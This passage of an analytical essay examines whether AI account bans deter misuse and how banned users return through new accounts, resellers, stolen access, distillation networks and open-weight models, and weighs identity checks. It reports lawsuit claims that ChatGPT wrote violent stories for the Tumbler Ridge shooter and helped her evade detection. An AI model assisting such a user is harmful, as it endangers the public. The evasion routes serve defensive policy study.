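But they may not have been afraid of losing their accounts. The two warnings that stressed what users would lose if suspended did worst, and neither had a statistically significant effect. Anonymous users and those with few followers should have had less to lose, but they did not respond measurably less than others. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings might simply have made people think about their language. Twitter had some success with prompts that contained no threat and asked people to reconsider an offensive reply before posting it.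 Of those who saw a prompt, 34% reviewed the reply first or didn't send it.

These results don't fit well with the view that deterrence depends on what a person stands to lose, but they don't refute it. Each group had only about 600 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between messages. Also, a tweet telling users what they would lose if suspended doesn't change what they would lose, and they already had a fair idea of what their accounts were worth to them.

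A warning from an AI company might work better, because the company can close the account. It might also provoke a backlash. Yildirim and colleagues found no backlash, but could not rule one out for official warnings. Their participants had chosen to follow the suspended person, which probably made news of the suspension more striking. ChatGPT users don't follow one another and rarely hear about a stranger's ban.

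The effect of a warning also depends on the type of misuse. People often post hateful tweets on impulse, and a reminder may be enough to make them reconsider, whereas a fraudster writing phishing emails is acting deliberately. If a 10% reduction for a week is typical of warnings, they would be useful against careless and impulsive users but would do little to stop a criminal business. This would fit the weak results for human users in Karami and colleagues' study of cancer misinformation.

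AI companies could test whether warnings reduce repeat violations. For minor violations, a company could send a warning to a random half of the users it catches and only block the answer for the rest, then compare how often each group breaks the rules over the next six months. It would need to count violations on other accounts it can trace to the same people, because a user who switched accounts would otherwise appear to have stopped.

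Google could learn something by counting how many of the people it let back into Antigravity connected a prohibited tool again. But a low number could have several explanations, including that these people had only just learned of the rule or had switched to an API key.

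## How banned users regain access

A ban deters people only if they cannot easily replace the account, and most banned users probably can. They can open a new account, buy access from an unofficial reseller, use a stolen account or switch to another model. The best-documented example is a Canadian teenager whom OpenAI banned in June 2025. She kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which the company discovered only after she had killed eight people. Bans still make misuse slower and less convenient, and resold access is often worse than the buyer expects, but these obstacles hinder some misusers much more than others.

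### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her in June 2025 without telling the police.

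OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26 (O'Leary, 2026). The company's software had flagged the account, and staff then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not report it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold at the time. According to one of the later lawsuits, the software had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

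OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, but it missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported that the company found her second account only after the police announced her name. OpenAI then gave the account to the police. Something in the account evidently tied it to her, at least once OpenAI knew whom to look for, but picking her out beforehand among hundreds of millions of users would have been much harder.

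O'Leary promised four changes:

- OpenAI would keep improving its criteria for telling the police, which no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack.
- It would set up a direct contact with Canadian police.
- ChatGPT would point distressed users to help in their own area.
- OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who return, starting with the most dangerous, and would periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags an account.

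O'Leary wrote that, under the newer criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company had begun revising those criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, and therefore before the shooting, but it apparently did not apply them to people it had already banned. Rechecking accounts previously banned for violence whenever the criteria change would be an easy precaution, because reviewers have already identified them.

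### The lawsuits

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in the spring for not alerting the police. Victims and relatives filed seven lawsuits in April. Witnesses announced another 30 at the start of September, and British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

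The September plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that company leaders vetoed it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who denied that the executive named in the suits took part in the original decision. O'Leary's letter does not mention a recommendation. The province filed its own suit later that month, and no court has yet tested the claims.

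On December 3 a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the exceptions include advice on weapons and explosives. In a complaint described in The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026), the husband of the murdered educational assistant says ChatGPT repeatedly wrote stories for Van Rootselaar in which she shot people. Chat logs in a court filing show that ChatGPT helped her evade detection, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026).

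OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company argues that it does not share a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also says ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and urged her to get professional help more than 500 times. Both sides could be right about the logs, since ChatGPT could have refused those requests and still granted others that it should have refused.

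*OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, covers OpenAI's account, in the same filing, of how Van Rootselaar reacted to those refusals. In the months after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in the fall of 2025, she received several cautious answers in a row and wrote that she disliked the new version and would use other AI tools. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

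She must have been using the second account by then, because OpenAI had closed the first in June. If OpenAI's version of events is accurate, unhelpful answers did more than the ban to drive her away from ChatGPT. But OpenAI is defending itself in court, and nobody has shown how much she used other tools afterwards. Even if the ban had kept her off ChatGPT, she might only have moved to a competitor a few months sooner.

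### What a ban or a call to the police could have prevented

An effective ban would have stopped ChatGPT from writing more stories for her or giving her any practical advice. It would not have taken away a weapon, alerted anyone around her or kept her off other chatbots. How much difference it would have made therefore depends on how much ChatGPT contributed to the attack, which the two sides dispute.

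A call to the police could have stopped the Tumbler Ridge shooter whichever chatbot she used after OpenAI banned her. Officers might have visited her home, looked for weapons or arranged a mental health assessment. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes British Columbia's claim that a single telephone call to the national police "could have prevented the tragedy". This is possible, but she attacked eight months after the ban, and the police would have needed grounds to act on conversations that OpenAI did not think showed an imminent threat.

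Spotting the second account could also have helped because a user who returns after a ban for violent content and asks for more of it has given the company a second warning. By late 2025, its reviewers might have judged the case differently. In such cases, detecting ban evasion may matter more as a reason to call the police than as a way to keep someone off ChatGPT.

Many people write violent fiction, so calling the police more often would also lead officers to question some of them at home about their stories.

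The threat of a ban was unlikely to deter this kind of attack, because an attacker who is prepared to die has little reason to worry about losing a ChatGPT account or even going to prison.

### Networks of accounts

Van Rootselaar needed only one new account, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

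Anthropic says the three companies used the answers for distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but these three distilled a competitor's model. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

The developers bought access from commercial resellers, which spread their customers' requests across many accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced accounts that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

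These networks also make it harder to tie misuse to a person. They mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers, so one account could carry many people's traffic. If Anthropic closes that account, the reseller can move those people to another, and they may never notice the ban.

For a reseller, bans work more like a tax than a threat. Let R be the cost of replacing an account and n the number of exchanges it handles before the company closes it:

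Added cost per exchange = R ÷ n

Anthropic's figures imply an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account. If replacing an account costs a hypothetical total of $10 and Anthropic closes each account after 700 exchanges, bans add about 1.4 cents to the cost of each exchange. Closing accounts after 70 exchanges would add 14 cents, which might put a reseller out of business if its prices are only slightly lower than the official ones.

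Anthropic competes with the three companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips, so it has reasons to make the campaigns sound threatening. It says that it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records and that industry partners confirmed some of the identifications, but it has not published those records. Its count of the accounts is probably more reliable than its claims about how much the distilled answers helped its rivals.

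Anthropic now shares technical signs of these networks with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. This could make replacing banned accounts more expensive everywhere, because a reseller that loses its accounts at one company could also lose them at others.

### What unofficial resellers sell

Many customers of unofficial resellers are researchers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models, ignore the developers' regional restrictions and do not document where the access comes from.

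The researchers began with papers accepted at two major AI conferences in 2024. Among those with public code, 92 projects used a language model through an API, and 21 of these used a shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same services, and repeated the search until they found no new ones. In total, they identified 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

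Most of the researchers who wrote the papers worked in places such as China, where some models are unavailable. Zhang and colleagues attribute the demand for shadow APIs to high prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions, and do not regard using one as misconduct in itself. Mostly honest customers may therefore be keeping resellers in business, and banned fraudsters can buy access from the same resellers. Resellers would lose some of their honest customers if AI companies served more countries, but the companies may have security or legal reasons not to do so.

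Resellers often do not provide the model they advertise. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model endpoints at three popular resellers. Eleven failed a test that identifies a model from the way it answers, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API but only about 37% through the three resellers.

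The safety of the answers was also unpredictable. Some endpoints scored lower than the official model on a measure of harmful output, while others scored nearly twice as high. A misuser might accept a less capable model if it refuses fewer requests.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested resellers with questions obscure enough that a model tends to give a characteristic answer, often a wrong one, and checked whether the reseller's version gave the same answers. Seven of 28 endpoints on six platforms did not match the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues found a higher failure rate, but the two studies used different tests and chose their endpoints separately, so the difference does not show that resellers have become more honest.

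Both studies give banned users a reason to distrust resellers, but Fang and colleagues' test also makes it easier to find an honest one. Fraudsters can run the test as easily as researchers can, and it costs about $0.67 even for GPT-6 Astra.

A reseller may also disappear. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found, and four of the 17 have already closed. Customers who had paid those four in advance would have had little chance of a refund.

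### Stolen and fraudulently opened accounts

Some resellers steal the access they sell. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes criminals who take over other people's AI accounts, or open accounts in bulk to collect free credit, and then sell the access at 70% to 90% below the usual price. Kirk works for Okta, which has a commercial interest in making the problem look large because it sells identity and login products and recommends some of them as a remedy.

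Okta examined stolen data that someone had posted online in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and contained thousands of working login tokens and dozens of working API keys. But the tokens were for major technology companies as well as AI companies, and a Google or Microsoft login gives access to many services, so the number of usable AI accounts is unclear.

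Okta also counted more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month at an AI video company that offered free trials. They came from only 251 internet addresses, an average of about 420 each. Kirk does not say how many succeeded. One reseller accidentally revealed that it had nearly 900 active users, which suggests a real business but not an enormous one.

At an 80% discount, a banned user who used to pay $200 a month would pay $40 for the same plan. Other people bear the expense. One software architect was billed $25,000 for use he had not authorized, and an organization was billed nearly $1 million.

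Closing a stolen account does little to the thief, who can use another one. It mainly affects the owner, who has already lost money and may now have to persuade the AI company that someone else broke its rules. Stolen accounts also mislead investigators, because the name on the account is the victim's. Kirk warns that attacks are far harder to trace when the attacker used stolen AI access.

Someone who buys a stolen account and knowingly uses it could be committing a crime, whereas opening a second account usually breaks only a contract. That risk might deter an ordinary user banned for a minor violation, but it would do little to deter someone who is already committing fraud.

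### When the replacement is worse

The cost of a ban depends on the quality of the replacement as well as its price. The model of deterrence introduced earlier put a user's loss at the value of the account, V, or the cost of a replacement and the interruption, R + I, whichever is smaller. That assumes the replacement is as good as the original. If it keeps only a share q of the original's value, the loss becomes the smaller of:

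V and R + I + (1 − q) × V

The anonymous user in the earlier example had an account worth $5,000, could replace it for $51 and had a 90% chance of losing it. With replacements of different quality, the figures are:

| Share of value kept (q) | Loss | Expected cost of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $51 | $46 |
| 90% | $551 | $496 |
| 50% | $2,551 | $2,296 |

A replacement that is only 10% worse makes the expected cost more than ten times as high. An unreliable reseller could therefore deter misuse more than a fairly large increase in the price of new accounts would.

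How much a banned user loses by switching to another model depends on the task. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) notes that a phishing email can look identical to a harmless one. A weaker model can probably write it well enough, so a scammer who switches keeps close to 100% of the value. Someone looking for unknown flaws in well-protected software may need the best model available, and would lose much more by switching.

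### Switching to another model

A user banned from ChatGPT can often open an account with a competitor the same day, without having to evade the ban. Most companies' general-purpose models can do much the same everyday work. The competitor can ban the user too, but it will usually have to detect the misuse itself.

Banned users can switch to open-weight models, which require no account. The *International AI Safety Report* put these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A ban therefore does much less to prevent a particular kind of misuse once an open-weight model is good enough for it. For example, a fraudster who was satisfied with last year's best model may already have a free substitute.

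Running a powerful model takes expensive hardware, and Zhang and colleagues note that it is often infeasible at home. Many people would have to rent computers or use a hosting company, and the provider could close their account. But many companies offer these services, and they may see less of what a customer does than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

Anthropic argues that models distilled from Claude, meaning trained on its answers, are unlikely to keep its safeguards, and that releasing them openly would spread their capabilities beyond anyone's control. If so, people who evade bans could help produce models that banned users can later run without an account. It is uncertain how much distillation contributes to those models, and Anthropic has an interest in saying that it contributes a lot.

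### Whether a license can do what a ban cannot

After someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer can still try to enforce the license. A behavioral-use license is a legal agreement that lets people use a model on condition that they avoid certain purposes, such as mass surveillance.

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) argues for behavioral use licenses because ethical guidelines are not enforceable and legislation is slow, whereas a developer can attach a license today. The licenses also let developers who worry about misuse share their work instead of withholding it. A user who breaks the conditions could face claims for breach of contract and for infringing the developer's intellectual property.

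Several of the paper's contributors belonged to an initiative that promotes such licenses, but they acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that the developer has to find out that someone has broken the conditions and then take them to court or arbitration.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that the developer would win, first because it may have no copyright to enforce. A model's weights may be purely functional, like a procedure, and copyright does not protect purely functional things. Developers probably do not own their models' output either.

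A claim for breach of contract can also fail. Some American courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying allowed by copyright law. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so if a user posts a model's output online and a stranger misuses it, the developer has no contract claim against the stranger.

Henderson and Lemley wrote that, by 2024, no model creator had sued for money or an injunction over these terms, and that the only enforcement had been some account suspensions. They thought image generators offered perfect test cases because the licenses generally forbid making sexual images of people without their consent, and many users had openly made such images. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that misused open models, but the models' creators did not.

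The lack of lawsuits may have a simpler explanation than copyright, since many of these users are anonymous and have too little money to be worth suing. Henderson and Lemley reply that AI companies can afford lawyers and that other lawyers would take some of the cases for free. This answers the objection about cost, but the lawyers would still have to identify the anonymous users.

Henderson and Lemley also see advantages in weak terms of use. AI companies use their terms to forbid competition and can use them to discourage honest research, so Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI are wrong.

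Under a 2024 California law, some AI providers must require their licensees to keep a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A provider that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The provider can shut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but the model will keep working if the licensee has downloaded the weights.

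Behavioral-use licenses are most likely to deter companies with reputations, assets and lawyers who read contracts. Such a company might avoid a forbidden use even if it would probably win in court, because a lawsuit is expensive and embarrassing. A person running a model at home has little reason to worry about the license, even if the copyright is strong, because nobody can see how they use the model.

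### What a ban still achieves

Bans can prevent some misuse even if every banned user comes back. If an account lasts a days before the company closes it, and the user needs b days to return, the share of time they spend locked out is:

b ÷ (a + b)

A scammer who needs one day to return after each ban is locked out 10% of the time if accounts last nine days, and half the time if the company closes each account after one day. Faster detection can therefore prevent a lot of misuse even when accounts are cheap. The effect is smaller for a scammer who keeps spare accounts ready, as the resale networks do.

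Returning users may also lose their saved conversations and settings. This matters most to someone in the middle of a long project, such as writing complicated malware. It matters less at Anthropic, which generally lets banned users export their data.

Another benefit of hosting a model is that the company has records of its use. After the shooting, OpenAI was able to give the police information about Van Rootselaar's second account, and her conversations are now central evidence for both the plaintiffs and the company. If she had used an open-weight model on her own computer, OpenAI would have had no records to provide.

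Closing an account immediately is not always best, because banned misusers learn that they have been noticed and may move to a service that keeps no records. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and followed it through to the launch of MiniMax's new model. Watching an account is reasonable when the harm is slow and commercial, but it is hard to defend when someone may be planning violence, unless the company has also told the police.

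### Which misusers each route suits

The routes back differ in price, skill and risk, so different misusers are likely to choose different ones:

| Route | Whom it suits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New account | Individuals who misuse a model occasionally | The company may recognize them |
| Unofficial reseller | Heavy users and people in unsupported countries | The model may be a fake, or the seller may vanish |
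| Stolen account | Criminals who already risk prosecution | The owner may notice the bill and cut them off |
| Another company's model | Anyone whose task does not need one particular model | The other company may ban them too |
| Open-weight model | Skilled users who want privacy | The model is weaker and needs costly hardware |

Careless or impulsive users may not take any of these routes, because a small inconvenience can be enough to deter them. Someone who lost an account over an angry message might appeal, wait or give up, even though a new account would be easy to get.

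A company that has built a product on one AI company's API would find it harder than an anonymous scammer to get around a ban. Moving to another model may mean rewriting and retesting its software, and it cannot easily serve customers through stolen accounts or a reseller that might soon disappear. Its name, bank account and contracts also make it easy to find. A ban could cost it months of revenue, so it has good reason to follow the rules, but it is also much less likely than the scammer to want to send phishing emails.

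## What know-your-customer checks add to a ban

A business has trouble getting around a ban because the AI company knows who it is. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks could make bans similarly hard for individuals to evade. A company can ban a person, rather than just an account, only if it can tell which other accounts belong to that person. In banking, where KYC checks are compulsory, many firms neglect them, and nobody has reliably measured how much crime they prevent. AI companies ask only some users for identification, so a banned user may be able to open another account without showing any. Checking everyone would make a ban far more serious for misusers, but also for people banned by mistake.

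### The steps a bank follows

Banks have to identify their customers mainly to prevent money laundering, in which criminals hide where their money came from. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write common rules, and nearly every country has since committed to them. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) explain in *Anonymous shell companies* that a bank must identify every account holder and the real owner of any company that holds an account. The same duty applies to casinos, lawyers and firms that set up companies for other people.

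AI companies take similar steps, though less thoroughly:

| Step | Bank | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Asks who the customer is and who is behind a company | Usually asks for little more than contact and payment details |
| Verify | Checks the answer against documents such as a passport | Asks some users for a photo ID and perhaps a selfie |
| Assess risk | Gives riskier customers more scrutiny | Vets applicants for restricted-access programs |
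| Monitor | Looks for suspicious transactions | Runs classifiers on conversations |
| Report | Tells the authorities, but not the customer | Reports child sexual abuse material and some threats of violence |
| Close | Ends the relationship | Bans the account and usually notifies the user |

Asking for a customer's identity achieves little without verifying it. Britain, for example, requires companies to name their real owners on a public register, but as of 2022 they did not have to provide proof. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports an owner listed as "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in "Heaven".

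Banks also have a stronger reason to follow the steps than AI companies do. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) notes that some banks have paid fines of several billion dollars for poor oversight. An AI company that lets a banned user return has usually broken only its own rules, although the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could change that.

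### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to prove their identity to use certain capabilities, as part of routine checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. They photograph a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. An outside company, Persona, collects and keeps the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

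A user who fails the check gets several more attempts and can then ask Anthropic for help through a form. Anthropic may still ban a user who passes for repeated violations, for being under 18, or for having opened the account in an unsupported location.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks, and some products require both. A business gives its legal name, its address and, if OpenAI asks, a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. An individual shows a physical ID and sometimes takes a selfie. OpenAI also occasionally asks users for ID to confirm they are eligible for its services. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company makes no exceptions.

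OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organization, and may block someone who tries to verify more. When OpenAI introduced the check for organizations in April 2025, Business Standard reported that one ID could verify an organization every 90 days, so a banned developer could have tried the same passport again three months later. The current rule should prevent this if OpenAI still recognizes the passport after closing the first account.

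On its help page, Anthropic does not mention a limit of one account per person. It says it uses identity data only to confirm who someone is and to meet its legal and safety obligations. Comparing a new user's passport with those of banned users would presumably count as a safety measure, but Anthropic does not say whether it does this. If it does not, someone banned from a verified account could open another with the same document.

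Failing OpenAI's check has milder consequences than a ban because the user keeps any access they already had, but a failure can be hard to correct. A developer posting as ryanlldridge submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical ID, then found that their organization could not try again.

### Asking for a company without showing ID

The best evidence on whether businesses check their customers comes from an experiment with shell companies, which do no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. Shell companies have legitimate uses, but a criminal can hide behind one if nobody knows who owns it.

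For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman invented 21 customers and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company formation firms in 182 countries. Each customer claimed to be a consultant who wanted lower taxes, limited liability and confidentiality, and asked what a company would cost and what identity documents the firm needed. Some customers looked harmless, some came from countries with a high risk of corruption and worked in government procurement, and some came from countries that people associate with terrorism and worked for a charity in Saudi Arabia.

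Of the firms that replied, 22% asked for no identification. Another 26% asked for some documents but did not insist on certified copies. Counts in the later paper by Findley, Gullo and colleagues imply that only about a quarter demanded the certified identification that the rules require. The rest refused the business.

A customer who wanted an untraceable company had to email about 12 firms on average to find one that would sell it without any identification, since 8.4% of all emails produced such an offer. The average was more than 25 emails in offshore tax havens and only about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD, which had pressed the havens to tighten their rules. Emailing that many firms takes about an afternoon, which is a very small obstacle for someone with a lot of money to hide.

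Emails that mentioned the international rules, with or without the penalties for breaking them, did not make firms more likely to comply. In the United States, however, saying that the federal tax agency enforced the rules raised the average number of emails needed from 9.5 to 13.2. Naming a feared enforcer may work better than a vague warning, but this was one of many comparisons and the result could be due to chance. Offering to pay extra made firms less likely to ask for certified documents.

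A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement. Ten percent of emails produced an offer without identification, compared with 8.7% in the first round by the later paper's count. The researchers had searched harder for firms the second time, so the two groups are not quite comparable and the increase may mean nothing. But governments had tightened the rules over the decade, so one would expect the share to have fallen.

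Banks did not do much better. According to ICIJ, the same three researchers later set up 12 real companies and asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries to provide accounts for them. Signs of terrorist financing made banks more likely to refuse or not reply. Otherwise, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports, the banks hardly distinguished between risky and harmless customers. It also made little difference whether the company claimed revenue of $500,000 or $30 million, so greed does not explain the banks' behavior very well. The researchers think large organizations may simply follow routines. Replying to an email is only the start of opening an account, though, and some of these banks might have looked more closely later.

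The routine is less of a problem when an AI company uses software to run the same check on every selected user, because the check doesn't depend on staff who may be bored or paid on commission. But the company still chooses which users to check, and it loses revenue from each one it turns away.

Official inspections might not reveal that a company had become lax. Allred and colleagues compared firms' replies with the Financial Action Task Force's ratings of countries. For two of the three relevant rules, the ratings predicted almost nothing about what firms did, and for the third they explained less than 4% of the variation. A regulator who wants to know whether AI companies keep banned users out should therefore not only read the companies' policies but also send test customers to try to get back in.

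### How much criminal money the rules stop

The banking rules are usually judged by the share of criminal money that authorities seize, which is very small. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, concludes that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures of about $3 billion intercepted out of $3 trillion a year, at a cost to businesses of more than $300 billion. interest.co.nz cites higher estimates, a United Nations figure of 0.2% worldwide from 2011 and a Europol figure of 1.1% for Europe from 2016.

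All of these percentages depend on the total amount of criminal money, which nobody knows. *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?* (Levi, Reuter and Haliday, 2018) finds no credible estimate of the total laundered, worldwide or for any country. The lack of a credible estimate also weakens the claim in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026) that decades of effort have not meaningfully reduced laundering. El Khoury, a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund, relies on long-standing estimates that put illicit finance at 2% to 5% of the world economy, and a range that wide could hide a large fall.

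Even an accurate seizure rate would be a poor measure of deterrence. If the rules scared every criminal away from the banks, authorities would have nothing to seize and the rate would be zero. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a blog post, argues that the rules work mainly by forcing criminals to use expensive workarounds. If launderers charged 10% to move money past the banks' checks, criminals would lose $300 billion a year in fees on Pol's total of $3 trillion, a hundred times what authorities seize. Much of that would go to other criminals, but the original crimes would still be less profitable.

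Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, describe the system as expensive and seemingly far from effective, though they concede that its effect is hard to measure. Joffe Trust's *Measuring the scale of UK money laundering* (2026) argues that without measurement there is no basis for judging whether the money spent produces results. AI companies could avoid this mistake with replacement accounts by recording how many banned users they catch returning before and after they introduce identity checks.

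### The price of another account

Researchers have price data for fake accounts, but not for laundering. Many online platforms text a code to a new user's phone to confirm that a person is signing up. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for customers who want fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks what these sellers charge, and an analysis of a year of its data published in Science in December 2025.

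The average price of a fake account was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. This suggests that identity checks can raise the price, even when someone other than the platform carries them out, but the researchers do not separate the effect of the ID rules from that of expensive SIM cards.

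The cheapest offers do not always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's worked over 90% of the time. If buyers also had to pay for failed attempts, each working account would cost about $1.24 at the first seller and $0.29 at the second, assuming both sellers charged the average American price.

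The anonymous user in the earlier example could replace a banned account for $1 and time worth $50, and had a 90% chance of losing it. Replacing the $1 with the price of a phone check gives:

| Country | Phone check | Total replacement cost | Expected cost of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $54.93 | $49 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $53.24 | $48 |
| United States | $0.26 | $50.26 | $45 |
| Britain | $0.10 | $50.10 | $45 |
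| Russia | $0.08 | $50.08 | $45 |

These averages cover many platforms, and the price for an AI account may differ. But a phone check would have to cost many times more than it does in Japan to deter a person whose account is worth $5,000.

Price matters more to people who need accounts in bulk. Phone checks for 24,000 accounts, as many as Anthropic linked to three Chinese developers, would cost about $6,000 at the American price and $118,000 at the Japanese one. A reseller can avoid the higher price by buying British numbers, unless the AI company requires a number from the country where the user seems to be. In September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries.

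A photo ID is harder to buy in bulk than a text message, but checking only some users wastes most of this advantage. Suppose an AI company asks a randomly chosen share c of new users for ID, and a banned user abandons the account whenever this happens. On average they need this many attempts:

Attempts = 1 ÷ (1 − c)

If each attempt costs $51, the result is:

| Share of new users asked for ID | Average attempts | Replacement cost | Expected cost of misuse |
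|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $51 | $46 |
| 20% | 1.25 | $64 | $57 |
| 50% | 2 | $102 | $92 |
| 90% | 10 | $510 | $459 |

Asking half of new users for ID adds less than $50 to a banned user's expected cost of returning. If the company asks everyone, the cost depends on the price of a convincing fake ID or of using someone else's real one. OpenAI's limit of one account per person helps, because a friend's passport then works only once.

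An AI company can do better than the figures in the table by choosing which users to ask for identification. If it picks those whose device or payment card resembles a banned user's, it could ask 5% of new users and still stop most banned users who return. It could also ask later, when the user has put work into the account and has more to lose by abandoning it.

### Misuse spread over many requests

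Identity checks can also help a company notice misuse. A harmful project may consist of many requests that each look innocent. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, give the example of a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, a question many people might ask for harmless reasons.

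Brown and colleagues compared detectors that judge each message separately with detectors that review the most suspicious messages in a user's history together. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, reviewing the history raised the larger detector's score from 0.71 to 0.86 and the smaller one's from 0.76 to 0.79. Both still raised many more false alarms when a misuser's harmful requests were rare among ordinary ones. The detectors were built on models from 2024, so a company could probably do better today.

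This method works only if the company knows that the requests come from the same person. Someone who divides a project among ten accounts leaves a tenth of the evidence in each. Brown and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that stronger identity or payment checks would make it harder to keep switching accounts. Such checks would therefore raise both the chance of getting caught (p) and the resulting loss (L) in the deterrence formula.

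A company can connect a person's accounts without knowing their name. A separate organization could inspect passports and give the AI company only a code unique to each passport holder, much like the once-only identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed for online groups. The company could then keep a banned user out without being able to attach a name to years of private conversations. However, it would need the organization's help to tell the police who someone was, which would slow it down in an emergency.

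### Computers for rent

A banned user can still run an open-weight model on a rented computer, so some people want the companies that rent out computing power to check their customers too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes such checks as part of a system for halting the training of very powerful models. Governments would track advanced chips from the factory onward, and sellers would have to know who was buying computing power and where the chips ended up. One of the contributors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt.

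The proposal is aimed at large training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention an initial threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, which only a large organization could reach. A scammer who rents one machine to run a finished model would stay far below it. To enforce a ban against that scammer, a cloud company would have to identify its smallest customers and have some idea of what they were running, but many businesses rent computers because they expect the owner not to look.

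Checks on large cloud customers could be more useful against the resale networks and the developers who buy from them, because training a model on millions of copied answers takes a lot of computing power. The checks would work only if most cloud companies took part. Otherwise a developer could rent from a company that doesn't check, just as a criminal needs only one careless seller of shell companies.

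### A shared list of banned users

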